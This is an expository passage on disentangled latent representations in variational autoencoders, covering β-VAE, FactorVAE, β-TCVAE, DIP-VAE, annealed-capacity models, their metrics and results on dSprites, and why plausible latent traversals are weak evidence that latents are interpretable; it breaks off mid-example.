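# Disentangled representations in variational autoencoders, and whether plausible decoded images show that latents are interpretable

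## What a variational autoencoder is and what disentanglement means

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each data item into a short list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the item from them. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the method, which researchers have since applied widely to images. A VAE trained on images can turn any list of latents into a picture, so a researcher can change one latent, leave the others alone and see what changes in the picture. If only the size of an object changes, that latent appears to stand for size. A representation is disentangled if each latent responds to one such property and hardly at all to the others. Much of the interest in disentangled representations comes from the hope that people will be able to interpret them.

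### One image through the model

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, built a dataset that has become a standard test of disentanglement. It is now called dSprites, but early papers call it "2D shapes". It contains 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a single shape. A program drew every image from five settings: shape (heart, oval or square), horizontal position (32 values), vertical position (32 values), scale (6 values) and rotation (40 values over a full turn). The dataset contains each combination once (3 × 32 × 32 × 6 × 40 = 737,280). Each setting is a factor of variation, meaning a property that varies independently of the others in the process that made the data.

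One of these images shows a small tilted heart near the top right corner. It enters the model as 4,096 pixel values. The encoder, the first half of the network, turns them into twenty numbers: a mean and a variance for each of ten latents (the number Higgins and colleagues used). Each pair describes a Gaussian, or bell curve, over the values of one latent. Together the ten curves form the posterior for this image, the distribution over latent values that could have produced it. The narrower a curve is, the more precisely the image determines the value of that latent.

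This posterior is an approximation. Computing the exact one requires an integral over all possible latent values, which is intractable even when the decoder has only one hidden layer. Kingma and Welling therefore trained the encoder to output the approximation directly.

The model next draws one value for each latent from its curve. It computes the draw as

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and $\varepsilon$ a random number from a standard Gaussian. All the randomness sits in $\varepsilon$. The training procedure can therefore calculate how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would alter the outcome, and adjust the encoder accordingly.

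The decoder, the second half of the network, receives only the ten sampled values. It outputs 4,096 probabilities, one for each pixel. In a well-trained model, these form a small tilted heart near the top right corner, perhaps a little blurred.

The model also needs a prior, a distribution for the latents before any image is encoded. Kingma and Welling's example uses independent standard Gaussians, each with mean zero and variance one. Drawing ten values from the prior and decoding them produces a new image.

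### The training objective

Training should make the images in the dataset as probable as possible under the model. That means raising $\log p(x)$ for each image $x$, but computing this quantity runs into the same intractable integral. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

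Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's posterior, $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over images, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The gap between the bound and $\log p(x)$ is the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the exact posterior, so the bound gets tighter as the encoder's approximation improves.

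The first part of the formula, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the original pixels are under the decoder's output, averaged over draws from the posterior. It is higher when the latents carry the information the decoder needs to redraw that particular image. Because the term sums over pixels, a property that affects many pixels counts for more than one that affects only a few.

The KL term pulls the other way. It rewards posteriors that look like the prior, and a posterior identical to the prior contains no information about the image. For Gaussians the cost of each latent has an exact formula:

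$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A latent with mean zero and variance one costs nothing. Suppose instead that one latent records the heart's horizontal position, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its cost is then about 2.9, and using the latent this way pays off only if knowing the position improves the reconstruction term by more than that. Some latents never earn their cost. Higgins and colleagues found that the informative latents in their trained model had the largest KL divergence from the prior, while for the uninformative ones it was close to zero. (The β in the name of their model is a weight on the KL term, which they set above one to encourage separate latents.)

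Neither term of the objective includes the factors that vary across the images, such as shape, position or size. The objective favours a compact code from which the decoder can reconstruct the data, but every latent in such a code can mix position with size. Higgins and colleagues therefore advise against using the likelihood of the data to judge disentanglement.

### One latent for one factor

The idea of disentangling is older than its use in VAEs. In *Representation Learning*, a survey of how networks learn useful features, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) pointed out that an image has several interacting causes, including the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. A shadow, for example, can make an edge appear where no object has one. Bengio et al. wanted representations that separate these causes.

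Bengio and colleagues also distinguished disentanglement from invariance. An invariant feature discards information. For example, a detector that responds to hearts wherever they appear can help identify the shape but not locate it. Since nobody knows in advance which properties a later task will need, they concluded that the safest course is to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

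The β-VAE paper calls a representation disentangled when single latents are sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively invariant to changes in the others. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), which introduced FactorVAE, uses almost the same wording. Both papers credit this definition to a survey by Bengio and colleagues, but the survey's discussion of disentangling is looser. It describes separating the explanatory sources without assigning one latent to each.

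The difference between a disentangled and an entangled representation is easy to see on dSprites. In the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained, one latent tracked horizontal position, another vertical position, a third scale, and two more rotation. They list no latent for shape and call the result good but not perfect. In an ordinary VAE with the same architecture, all but one latent mixed at least two factors.

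One can check the definition in two ways. The first is to change a factor in an image, encode the new image and see which latents change. The second is to change a latent, decode the result and see which factor changes. Higgins and colleagues plotted both for their model. The two checks can disagree, because a latent set by hand may give the decoder a combination of values that the encoder never produces.

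Kim and Mnih admit that the definition is simplistic. It doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors, so it suits synthetic data better than most real data. They add that the field has no canonical definition of disentanglement.

### Independent, disentangled and interpretable latents

Independence, disentanglement and interpretability are different properties, though papers on VAEs often use the words interchangeably. Latents are statistically independent when knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. They are disentangled when each responds to one factor of variation. A latent is interpretable when a person can correctly state its effect and use that statement to predict what the model will do with new inputs.

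Principal components analysis (PCA), a method of compressing data, shows how much the first two can differ. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The coordinates along these directions serve as latents. They are uncorrelated by construction but not necessarily independent, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. PCA chooses the directions from how pixel values vary together, so they need not correspond to position, scale or any other factor. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about independent component analysis, a related method that aims for full independence.

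In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) tested PCA on 200,000 images of a teapot, which they generated from five known factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. The first PCA latent carried information about almost all five. On a scale where 1 means that each latent carries information about only one factor, PCA scored 0.29 and an ordinary VAE 0.67 when linear models predicted the factors from the latents. More flexible predictors raised the scores to 0.50 and 0.86. Higgins and colleagues had found the opposite order on dSprites with a different metric, measuring PCA at 84.9 per cent and the ordinary VAE at 61.6. The argument that uncorrelated latents are not necessarily disentangled rests on how PCA works, so it doesn't depend on any of these scores.

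Kim and Mnih describe an extreme case in which an encoder returns the prior for every image. Its latents are then perfectly independent but contain no information about the data.

*Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) gives a subtler example, using images of a simple room in which one latent controls the colour of the wall and another the colour of the floor. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces new latents that are the sum and the difference of the old ones, suitably scaled. If the old latents were independent standard Gaussians, so are the new ones, but each new latent changes the wall and floor together. A test for independence cannot detect this difference, which a person sees at once.

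Independence between latents is not necessary for disentanglement either, if disentanglement means that each latent responds to only one factor. For example, removing most of the images with a large shape on the left from dSprites makes scale and horizontal position correlated in the data. A latent that encodes only scale will then be correlated with one that encodes only horizontal position.

Interpretability does not follow from disentanglement and does not require it. A latent that moves a shape along the diagonal of the image mixes horizontal and vertical position, so it is entangled with respect to the dSprites factors, but anyone can describe its effect and predict the next image. The rotation latents in the β-VAE encode a single factor but are harder to interpret. Their values rise and fall once per full turn for the heart, twice for the oval and four times for the square, matching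 each shape's symmetry. Someone who learned how a latent relates to angle from hearts alone would therefore make wrong predictions for squares.

Some definitions of disentanglement include interpretability. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) characterises disentangled representations as informative, separable and interpretable, and Zhu and colleagues use three similar properties. In this literature, interpretability usually means that a latent corresponds to a concept people already have, such as wall colour. Higgins and colleagues treat success with a very simple classifier as a sign of interpretability, but none of these criteria involves asking a person what a latent does.

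### Rival definitions

The definition of disentanglement as one latent for one factor does not specify whether a factor may be encoded in two latents, whether a model may ignore a factor, or what to do when the data have no agreed list of factors. Three proposals from 2018 and 2019 resolve these questions differently.

Eastwood and Williams define an ideal representation as one in which the latents are the factors themselves, in any order and on any scale, and any extra latents are unused. They then measure three ways in which a representation can differ from this ideal.

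- Disentanglement, in their narrower use of the word, is high when each latent captures at most one factor.
- Completeness is high when a single latent captures each factor.
- Informativeness is high when a predictor can recover the values of the factors from the latents with little error.

A representation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The β-VAE trained on dSprites spread rotation over two latents, which resembled the sine and cosine of the angle. Each of the two encodes only rotation, so the split lowers completeness but not disentanglement. A model that encoded position and scale in separate latents and left out rotation would score lower on informativeness. Only this account treats using a second latent for the same factor as a fault. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that the fault is sometimes unavoidable, because angles are circular and a single latent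 with a Gaussian prior lies on a line. The best-scoring model in their own test still needed three latents for the teapot's horizontal viewing angle.

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) start from transformations instead of a list of factors. Their example is a small grid world in which one object can move left, right, up and down and can change colour around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The possible changes form a mathematical group, meaning a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. This group splits into three subgroups, one each for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

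Write $w$ for a state of the world, $f(w)$ for the latents that result when the model encodes a picture of it, and $g$ for a transformation. The definition has three conditions. Each $g$ must have a counterpart that acts on the latents. Changing the world and then encoding must give the same result as encoding and then applying the counterpart, that is,

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w).$$

The latent space must also split into subspaces, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays fixed under all the others.

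A subspace may contain several latents, and its axes may point in any direction. The latent for diagonal movement and a second latent for the other diagonal are therefore disentangled if position counts as a single subgroup. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) uses this division, with one subgroup for an object's position and another for its size. The same pair of latents would lose points for both disentanglement and completeness under Eastwood and Williams's measures.

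The sine-and-cosine arrangement also fully satisfies the definition. Higgins and colleagues construct such a representation for the grid world, with two latents for each of the three properties, so that every move or change of colour is a rotation within one pair. A VAE variant that they trained on the same world learned one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, but did not preserve the circular structure.

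The definition also rules out using three separate latents for a solid object's rotations about the x, y and z axes. Turning an object by 90 degrees about x and then about y leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in reverse order. Because the order matters, the group of rotations does not split into independent rotations about each axis, and a disentangled representation has to encode orientation as a whole in one subspace.

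Higgins and colleagues take the choice of subgroups as given, which is the weak point of their definition. A group may split in more than one way, and not every split is helpful. If the grid is six squares wide, for example, the horizontal moves split further into a subgroup of order two and one of order three. A representation could then have one latent for whether the column number is odd or even and another for its remainder when divided by three. It would meet all the conditions, but few people would find it natural. Higgins and colleagues regard only some splits as natural, and they suggest that an agent might discover these by acting on the world, but their definition contains no test for naturalness.

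In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues doubt that independent factors are the right target for real data. A photograph of a street depends on far more factors than a model has latents. Many of these factors are related, and there may be no well-defined set to recover. The paper proposes a broader notion, decomposition, with two requirements.

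One requirement is a suitable amount of overlap, the extent to which the posteriors of different images cover the same latent values. With too little overlap, the code becomes a lookup table in which each image has its own region of latent space and neighbouring regions need not encode similar images. With too much, the latents no longer distinguish one image from another. The other requirement is that the aggregate posterior, the average of the posteriors over the whole dataset, should match a prior the researcher has chosen to express the desired structure.

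Disentanglement in the sense of independent latents is then the special case where the prior treats the latents as independent. Other priors express clusters, hierarchies, or sparse codes in which only a few latents are active for any one image. For dSprites, a researcher might choose a prior with three clusters, hoping to get one for each shape. If the aggregate posterior formed those clusters with suitable overlap, the decomposition would have succeeded, even if no single latent represented shape and the latents depended on one another. Eastwood and Williams would consider such a code incomplete. The symmetry-based account does not obviously apply to it, because that account relies on changes that preserve an object's identity, and turning a heart into a square produces a different object.

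Mathieu and colleagues accept that their notion is subjective, because someone has to choose the prior, and reply that the demand for independence is a subjective choice as well. The reply is fair, but the freedom has a price. With the usual Gaussian prior, the rotated wall-and-floor latents match the target exactly as well as the original ones. Success at decomposition thus gives no assurance that any single latent has a meaning of its own. (Readers may meet the word in another sense: *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) uses it for splitting a signal into parts, and still scores the outcome with disentanglement metrics.)

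### Latent traversals

All of Eastwood and Williams's measures require the true factors, which are rarely available outside synthetic datasets. Researchers have therefore relied on inspecting latent traversals. A latent traversal is a row of images decoded while one latent varies over a range, often from −3 to 3, and the others stay fixed at the values inferred from a starting image. The images are visually plausible if they look realistic and seem to change in a sensible way, as when a face turns steadily from left to right.

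In 2018, Eastwood and Williams described visual inspection as the standard way to evaluate disentanglement. That year, Kim and Mnih called traversals the only viable option for data without known factors, but warned that they are too subjective for reliable comparisons. A traversal shows what the decoder does along one line through latent space, starting from one image. Disentanglement concerns how a latent relates to the factors across the whole dataset, while interpretability concerns what a person can correctly predict. This leaves open what a viewer can learn about a latent from a realistic row of images.

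## How training objectives encourage separate latents

The ordinary VAE objective does not favour separate latents, so most methods for learning them change the objective, either by strengthening the existing penalty on the latents or by adding a new one. Neither change requires knowing the factors that generated the data. Both affect the sharpness of the decoded images, and the more entangled models often produce the sharpest ones.

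### β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues began with a constrained problem. The model should reconstruct images as accurately as possible while the posterior stays within a set distance ε of the prior:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) < \varepsilon$$

A standard technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, replaces the limit with a price β on each unit of KL divergence. Normally one fixes ε and solves for β. Higgins and colleagues choose β directly, and the constant βε then has no effect on the solution. This leaves the β-VAE objective:

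$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Setting β to one gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected larger values to encourage separate latents for two reasons. Larger values limit the information in the latents, which favours an efficient code, and if independent factors generated the data, an efficient code may well record them separately. Larger values also keep the posterior closer to the prior, which treats the latents as independent, so the posterior should be less likely to make them depend on each other.

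On dSprites, a β of 4 raised the score on the β-VAE disentanglement metric from 61.6 to 99.2 per cent. The best value varied widely between datasets. The β-VAE experiments used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Models with more latents also needed a higher β.

As β increases, disentanglement first rises and then falls. When β is too small, the latents have so much capacity that the model can encode the factors in almost any mixture. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess et al., 2018) illustrates this with images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE (β = 1) spread the two factors over four latents, and in places a small change in one latent made the dot jump or produced two dots. With β at 150, the model used only two latents, and changing either one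 moved the dot smoothly.

When β is too large, the latents can hold less information than the factors contain. Higgins and colleagues argue that the code must then be entangled, because the model has to encode several factors in too few latents to cover the variation in the data.

Without labels, the right β is hard to find. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing it by inspecting latent traversals, and on dSprites the values they chose by eye closely matched those chosen with their metric. A researcher who does this selects a model because its traversals look good, so those traversals are then weak evidence that the model is disentangled.

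### What the KL term penalises

The KL term combines several penalties, and only one of them concerns dependence between latents. To see this, write $q(z)$ for the aggregate posterior, the average of $q(z|x)$ over all images. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ gives

$$\log \frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log \frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Now average both sides over the images and over draws from their posteriors. The left side becomes the average KL term. The first part on the right becomes the mutual information $I(x;z)$, which measures how much the latents reveal about which image the encoder received. The second part depends on the image only through $z$, so it becomes a divergence between two distributions of latents:

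$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Kim and Mnih explained β-VAE using a result from earlier work, which splits the KL term in the VAE objective into the mutual information between images and latents and the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. Raising β pulls the aggregate posterior towards a prior with independent latents, which should help disentanglement, but it also penalises the information that the latents carry about the image.

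Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, divided the second part further. If the prior is a product of separate distributions, one can multiply and divide by $\prod_j q(z_j)$, the product of the latents' own distributions across the dataset. The average KL term then has three parts:

$$I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right)$$

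The middle part, the total correlation, measures every kind of dependence among the latents, not just linear correlation, and is zero only when they are independent. The last part compares each latent's overall distribution with its prior, separately for each latent. β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, and Chen and colleagues attribute β-VAE's success to the penalty on total correlation.

### Why a higher β blurs the images

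Suppose a single latent encodes the horizontal position of a shape. Its posterior means follow a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 0.99 across the dataset, and each posterior has variance 0.01. Averaging the posteriors gives exactly the standard Gaussian prior, so the last two parts of the KL term are zero. The latent still contributes about 2.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to the KL term, all of it mutual information. A β of 4 raises this penalty to 9.2 nats, even though the latent is perfectly disentangled.

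The encoder can reduce the KL term by making the posteriors wider. If the posteriors have variance 0.25 and their means have variance 0.75, the aggregate posterior still matches the prior, and the KL term before multiplying by β falls to 0.7 nats. But the latent records position less precisely. With 32 equally common positions, the uncertainty near the middle of the range grows from about one step to about six.

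The decoder therefore receives a value compatible with many positions. To maximise the reconstruction term, it should set each pixel's probability to the proportion of compatible images in which that pixel is white. The result is an average of shifted shapes, which looks like a smear.

Higgins and colleagues found that models with good reconstructions tended to have entangled latents, while those with disentangled latents tended to produce blurry images. They also found that a high β can remove factors that change only a few pixels. The blur comes from penalising the information that latents carry about the image, so a method that penalises only dependence between latents might avoid it.

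### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih keep the ordinary VAE objective and subtract an extra penalty on total correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The ordinary KL term already includes the total correlation once, so the total correlation has a total weight of $1 + \gamma$. The weight on mutual information stays at one.

The penalty is hard to compute. On dSprites, $q(z)$ is an average of 737,280 Gaussians, so evaluating it exactly at a single point requires a pass through the whole dataset. FactorVAE needs only samples from $q(z)$, which are easy to draw. Each training step has four stages.

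1. Draw 64 images at random, encode them and sample one set of latents from each posterior. These are samples from $q(z)$.
2. Update the encoder and decoder to improve the objective, using a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the total correlation.
3. Encode another 64 images, sample their latents and shuffle the values of each latent separately across the batch. A shuffled code may combine the position latent of one image with the scale latent of another. Each latent keeps its own distribution but loses its connection to the others, so the shuffled codes approximate samples from $\prod_j q(z_j)$.
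4. Train the discriminator to distinguish the unshuffled codes from stage 1 from the shuffled codes from stage 3.

If two latents both record horizontal position, for example, their values agree in the unshuffled codes and usually disagree in the shuffled ones. The discriminator can easily tell the two sets of codes apart, so the penalty is high.

Let $D(z)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code is unshuffled. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible discriminator outputs $q(z)/(q(z) + \prod_j q(z_j))$. It follows that

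$$\frac{D(z)}{1 - D(z)} = \frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}.$$

The average logarithm of this ratio over unshuffled codes is the total correlation. If the latents are independent, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the estimated total correlation is zero.

Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and a higher γ made it lower, so the estimate was good enough to guide training.

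On dSprites, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 over ten training runs on a metric that Kim and Mnih designed, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE setting. The two had about the same reconstruction error. Both models captured position and scale but did poorly on rotation and shape. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of coloured objects in a simple room, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570).

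Kim and Mnih also compared newly generated images from the best models. On dSprites, FactorVAE's images looked more like the dataset, while β-VAE sometimes drew two shapes in one image. Yet β-VAE had the higher estimated log-likelihood (−46.1 against −51.9). On 3D Shapes, β-VAE produced the more coherent images, but FactorVAE had the higher likelihood. Realistic samples are therefore a poor guide even to how well a model fits its data.

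### β-TCVAE

Chen and colleagues independently arrived at an objective equivalent to FactorVAE's. Their β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts of the KL term at weight one, so a β of 6 in β-TCVAE corresponds to a γ of 5 in FactorVAE. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation.

β-TCVAE has no discriminator and estimates the density $q(z)$ from the images in the current batch. The obvious way to do this is to average the posterior densities of a random set of images. This fails because posteriors are narrow. A code sampled from one image's posterior has almost no density under the others, so the estimate is far too low unless the set happens to include the right image. Kim and Mnih had tried this approach and obtained negative values for the total correlation even with 10,000 images, although a KL divergence cannot be negative.

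Chen and colleagues evaluate each sampled code under the posteriors of all the images in the batch, including the image it came from. With $M$ images in the batch and $N$ in the dataset, their estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log q(z)\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\left[\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q(z_i|x_j)\right],$$

where $z_i$ is a code sampled from the posterior of image $x_i$. A similar formula gives the densities of the separate latents. The estimate is biased downwards, but it needs no second network and no extra settings.

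Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE offered a better trade-off between fitting the data and disentangling the factors than β-VAE did, particularly at high β. Removing β-TCVAE's penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. β-VAE's worse trade-off therefore seems to come from multiplying that penalty by β, since the penalty did little damage at its normal weight.

FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE in dSprites experiments with fully connected networks. Kim and Mnih had found the opposite with convolutional networks, so the ranking depends on the architecture. Results also depend on the initialization. Half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively high, but others with the same settings did poorly. Later comparisons over many random seeds give further reason not to rank these methods on a few runs.

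### DIP-VAE

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their DIP-VAE (the letters stand for "disentangled inferred prior") pushes the covariance matrix of the latents towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If $C$ is the covariance matrix, the objective is

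$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 - \lambda_d \sum_i (C_{ii} - 1)^2.$$

The first penalty discourages correlation between latents. The second keeps the variance of each latent near one, since otherwise the model could reduce the correlations by shrinking the latents.

The method has two versions. DIP-VAE-I computes $C$ from the posterior means alone, so every latent has to vary across the dataset. If there are more latents than factors, the model may split a factor across several latents. DIP-VAE-II computes $C$ from the aggregate posterior, which also includes the variance within each posterior. The posterior for an unneeded latent can then match the prior, with mean zero and variance one.

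Both penalties are easy to estimate from a batch, and neither penalises a latent merely for being precise. The position latent in the earlier example, with variances of 0.99 and 0.01, satisfies DIP-VAE-II exactly. But as with PCA, uncorrelated latents can still be dependent. If one latent is the square of another, suitably shifted and scaled, their covariance can be zero. For dSprites, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third-order moments to DIP-VAE-II, which penalises some of these dependencies.

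The table gives their results on dSprites. The first score uses the metric of Higgins and colleagues. The second uses SAP, a metric the paper introduced, which is high when one latent predicts a factor much better than any other latent does.

| Model | Higgins metric (%) | SAP | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.042 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.081 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.550 | 0.0113 |
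| DIP-VAE-I, λ = 10 | 98.7 | 0.189 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ = 5 | 95.3 | 0.219 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ = 500 | 98.0 | 0.525 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I has the highest score on the first metric and reconstructs almost as well as the ordinary VAE. But Kumar and colleagues judged from the traversals that the β-VAE with β = 60 was better disentangled, even though all its images were hazy blobs. That β-VAE also scores higher on SAP, but this is not independent support, because they proposed SAP partly for its agreement with traversals. The β-VAE with β = 4 scored 80.7 in this comparison, far below the 99.2 that Higgins and colleagues had obtained with the same β and metric.

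Kumar and colleagues claim that their penalty introduces no conflict between disentanglement and fitting the data, but their results only partly support this. DIP-VAE-II needed a heavy penalty to reach a SAP score close to that of the strong β-VAE, and its reconstruction error was then more than four times that of the ordinary VAE. The CelebA results support the claim better. There, DIP-VAE-I nearly matched the SAP score of a strong β-VAE (3.69 against 3.72) with a little over half of that β-VAE's reconstruction error.

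### Why independence is not enough

Penalizing total correlation cannot rule out an encoder that returns the prior for every image, because that encoder's total correlation is already zero. Kim and Mnih note that it is also zero when all the latents except one have collapsed to the prior, because the remaining latent has nothing to depend on. That latent may still mix position, scale and rotation. They therefore compare models at similar reconstruction errors, and recommend choosing the lowest β or γ among the settings that disentangle about equally well.

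Good reconstruction and low total correlation do not guarantee that each latent represents a single factor. Rotating the wall and floor latents mixes the two factors but changes neither the total correlation nor the information the latents carry. An impossibility theorem extends this point to unsupervised methods in general.

### Raising the capacity gradually

Burgess and colleagues control the amount of information more directly. They choose a target $C$ for the KL divergence and penalise any departure from it:

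$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \gamma\,\left|D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) - C\right|$$

Here γ is 1,000, large enough to keep the divergence close to the target $C$. On dSprites, $C$ rises from 0 to 25 nats over the first 100,000 training steps. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this model AnnealedVAE, now its common name.

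At first the latents can hold very little information, so the model should encode whatever improves the reconstruction most. Burgess and colleagues tested this by giving a decoder the true factors of dSprites, each with an amount of noise that training could adjust. Below 5 nats, the decoder received information only about position. Information about scale followed at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because misplacing the shape by a few pixels ruins the reconstruction. The order therefore reflects how much each factor affects the pixels, not how important it is to a person.

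Each factor had its own channel from the start, so this experiment could not show whether a VAE would put new factors in separate latents. Burgess and colleagues give two reasons to expect that it would. Limited capacity makes the posteriors of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong image, and the resulting error is smallest when images with similar codes also look alike. A new factor can also vary smoothly in an unused latent without disturbing the other latents.

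This alone would not stop the latents from mixing factors. The second reason they separate is that factors need different amounts of precision. The encoder gives each latent its own variance but cannot make the posterior narrower along a diagonal between two latents, so it can encode position precisely and scale roughly only if they are in different latents. This does not explain why horizontal and vertical position should separate, since both received equal capacity throughout the experiment.

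A VAE trained with this schedule on a coloured version of dSprites had separate latents for position, scale, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. Its reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals by eye. Burgess and colleagues give no disentanglement scores, so the evidence for disentanglement is the traversals. They also show smooth, reasonable-looking traversals for chair images, but acknowledge that it is unclear what the latents should represent there.

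The target also controls the whole KL term, which includes the information the latents carry about the image and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Identifying one of 737,280 images takes at most 13.5 nats, so when the KL divergence is 23.8 nats, at least 10 nats come from the mismatch.

### Recent objectives

A capacity target limits how much the latents encode, and a total correlation penalty discourages dependence between them. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine the two in a model called bfVAE, which minimises

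$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta\left|D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) - C\right| + \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

averaged over the data. As in AnnealedVAE, $C$ starts at zero and rises. Several earlier models are special cases. Setting $C$ and γ to zero gives β-VAE, while setting $C$ to zero and β to one gives FactorVAE. With γ at zero and a rising $C$, the objective is that of AnnealedVAE.

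Lang and colleagues tested bfVAE mainly on tables of numbers. On a simulated table with 100 columns generated from six factors, bfVAE, FactorVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE all achieved perfect average scores on the metrics of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih. However, bfVAE had a reconstruction error of 0.39, compared with 1.28 to 1.49 for the other three. On a smaller table with 15 columns and four factors, bfVAE scored 0.99 on Kim and Mnih's metric, ahead of FactorVAE at 0.90, although β-VAE had a lower reconstruction error (0.64 against 0.75).

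β-VAE also reconstructed both tables much better than the ordinary VAE did. A β above one should have the opposite effect, so this baseline probably used a smaller value. Lang and colleagues argue that strong compression suits images, in which neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but discards useful detail from tables.

On CelebA, bfVAE had a reconstruction error of 11.1, compared with 10.2 for the ordinary VAE and 19.6 for β-VAE. CelebA has no known generative factors, and the comparison of disentanglement relies on a label-free index that Lang and colleagues devised. Because bfVAE contains β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases, some of its advantage may also come from having more settings to tune.

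*Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues, 2026) changes the prior instead of adding a penalty. Its model, LBM-VAE, sorts images into clusters and latents into groups during training, and each combination of a cluster and a group has its own Gaussian. An image's cluster affects all of its latents, so the latents need not be independent across the dataset. A factor such as colour can occupy a whole group.

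In tests on 3D Shapes with ten random seeds, LBM-VAE averaged 0.90 on Eastwood and Williams's measure of disentanglement, while two earlier models, β-TCVAE and β-VAE, averaged 0.74 and 0.60. This measure allows a factor to occupy several latents. LBM-VAE also outperformed both models on a metric from Chen and colleagues that favours one latent per factor, scoring 0.45 against 0.31 and 0.27. However, β-VAE reached 0.62 on that metric with an added penalty that encourages latent values to occur in every combination without requiring the latents to be independent.

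Essalih and colleagues set the maximum number of groups to the number of true factors and the number of clusters to the number of object shapes. These numbers would be unknown for most real data. Even with this information, one learned group mixed the object's colour and shape with the floor's colour.

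## Why latent axes may or may not match the factors behind the data

The images alone do not determine the directions of the latent axes, so rotating the wall and floor latents mixes the two factors but leaves the latents independent and the reconstructions unchanged.

### A dot with two sets of latents

Suppose that every image in a dataset shows a single dot. Its horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, measured from the centre, are independent standard normals (standard Gaussians). One model uses $x$ and $y$ as its latents. Another measures the dot's position along the two diagonals:

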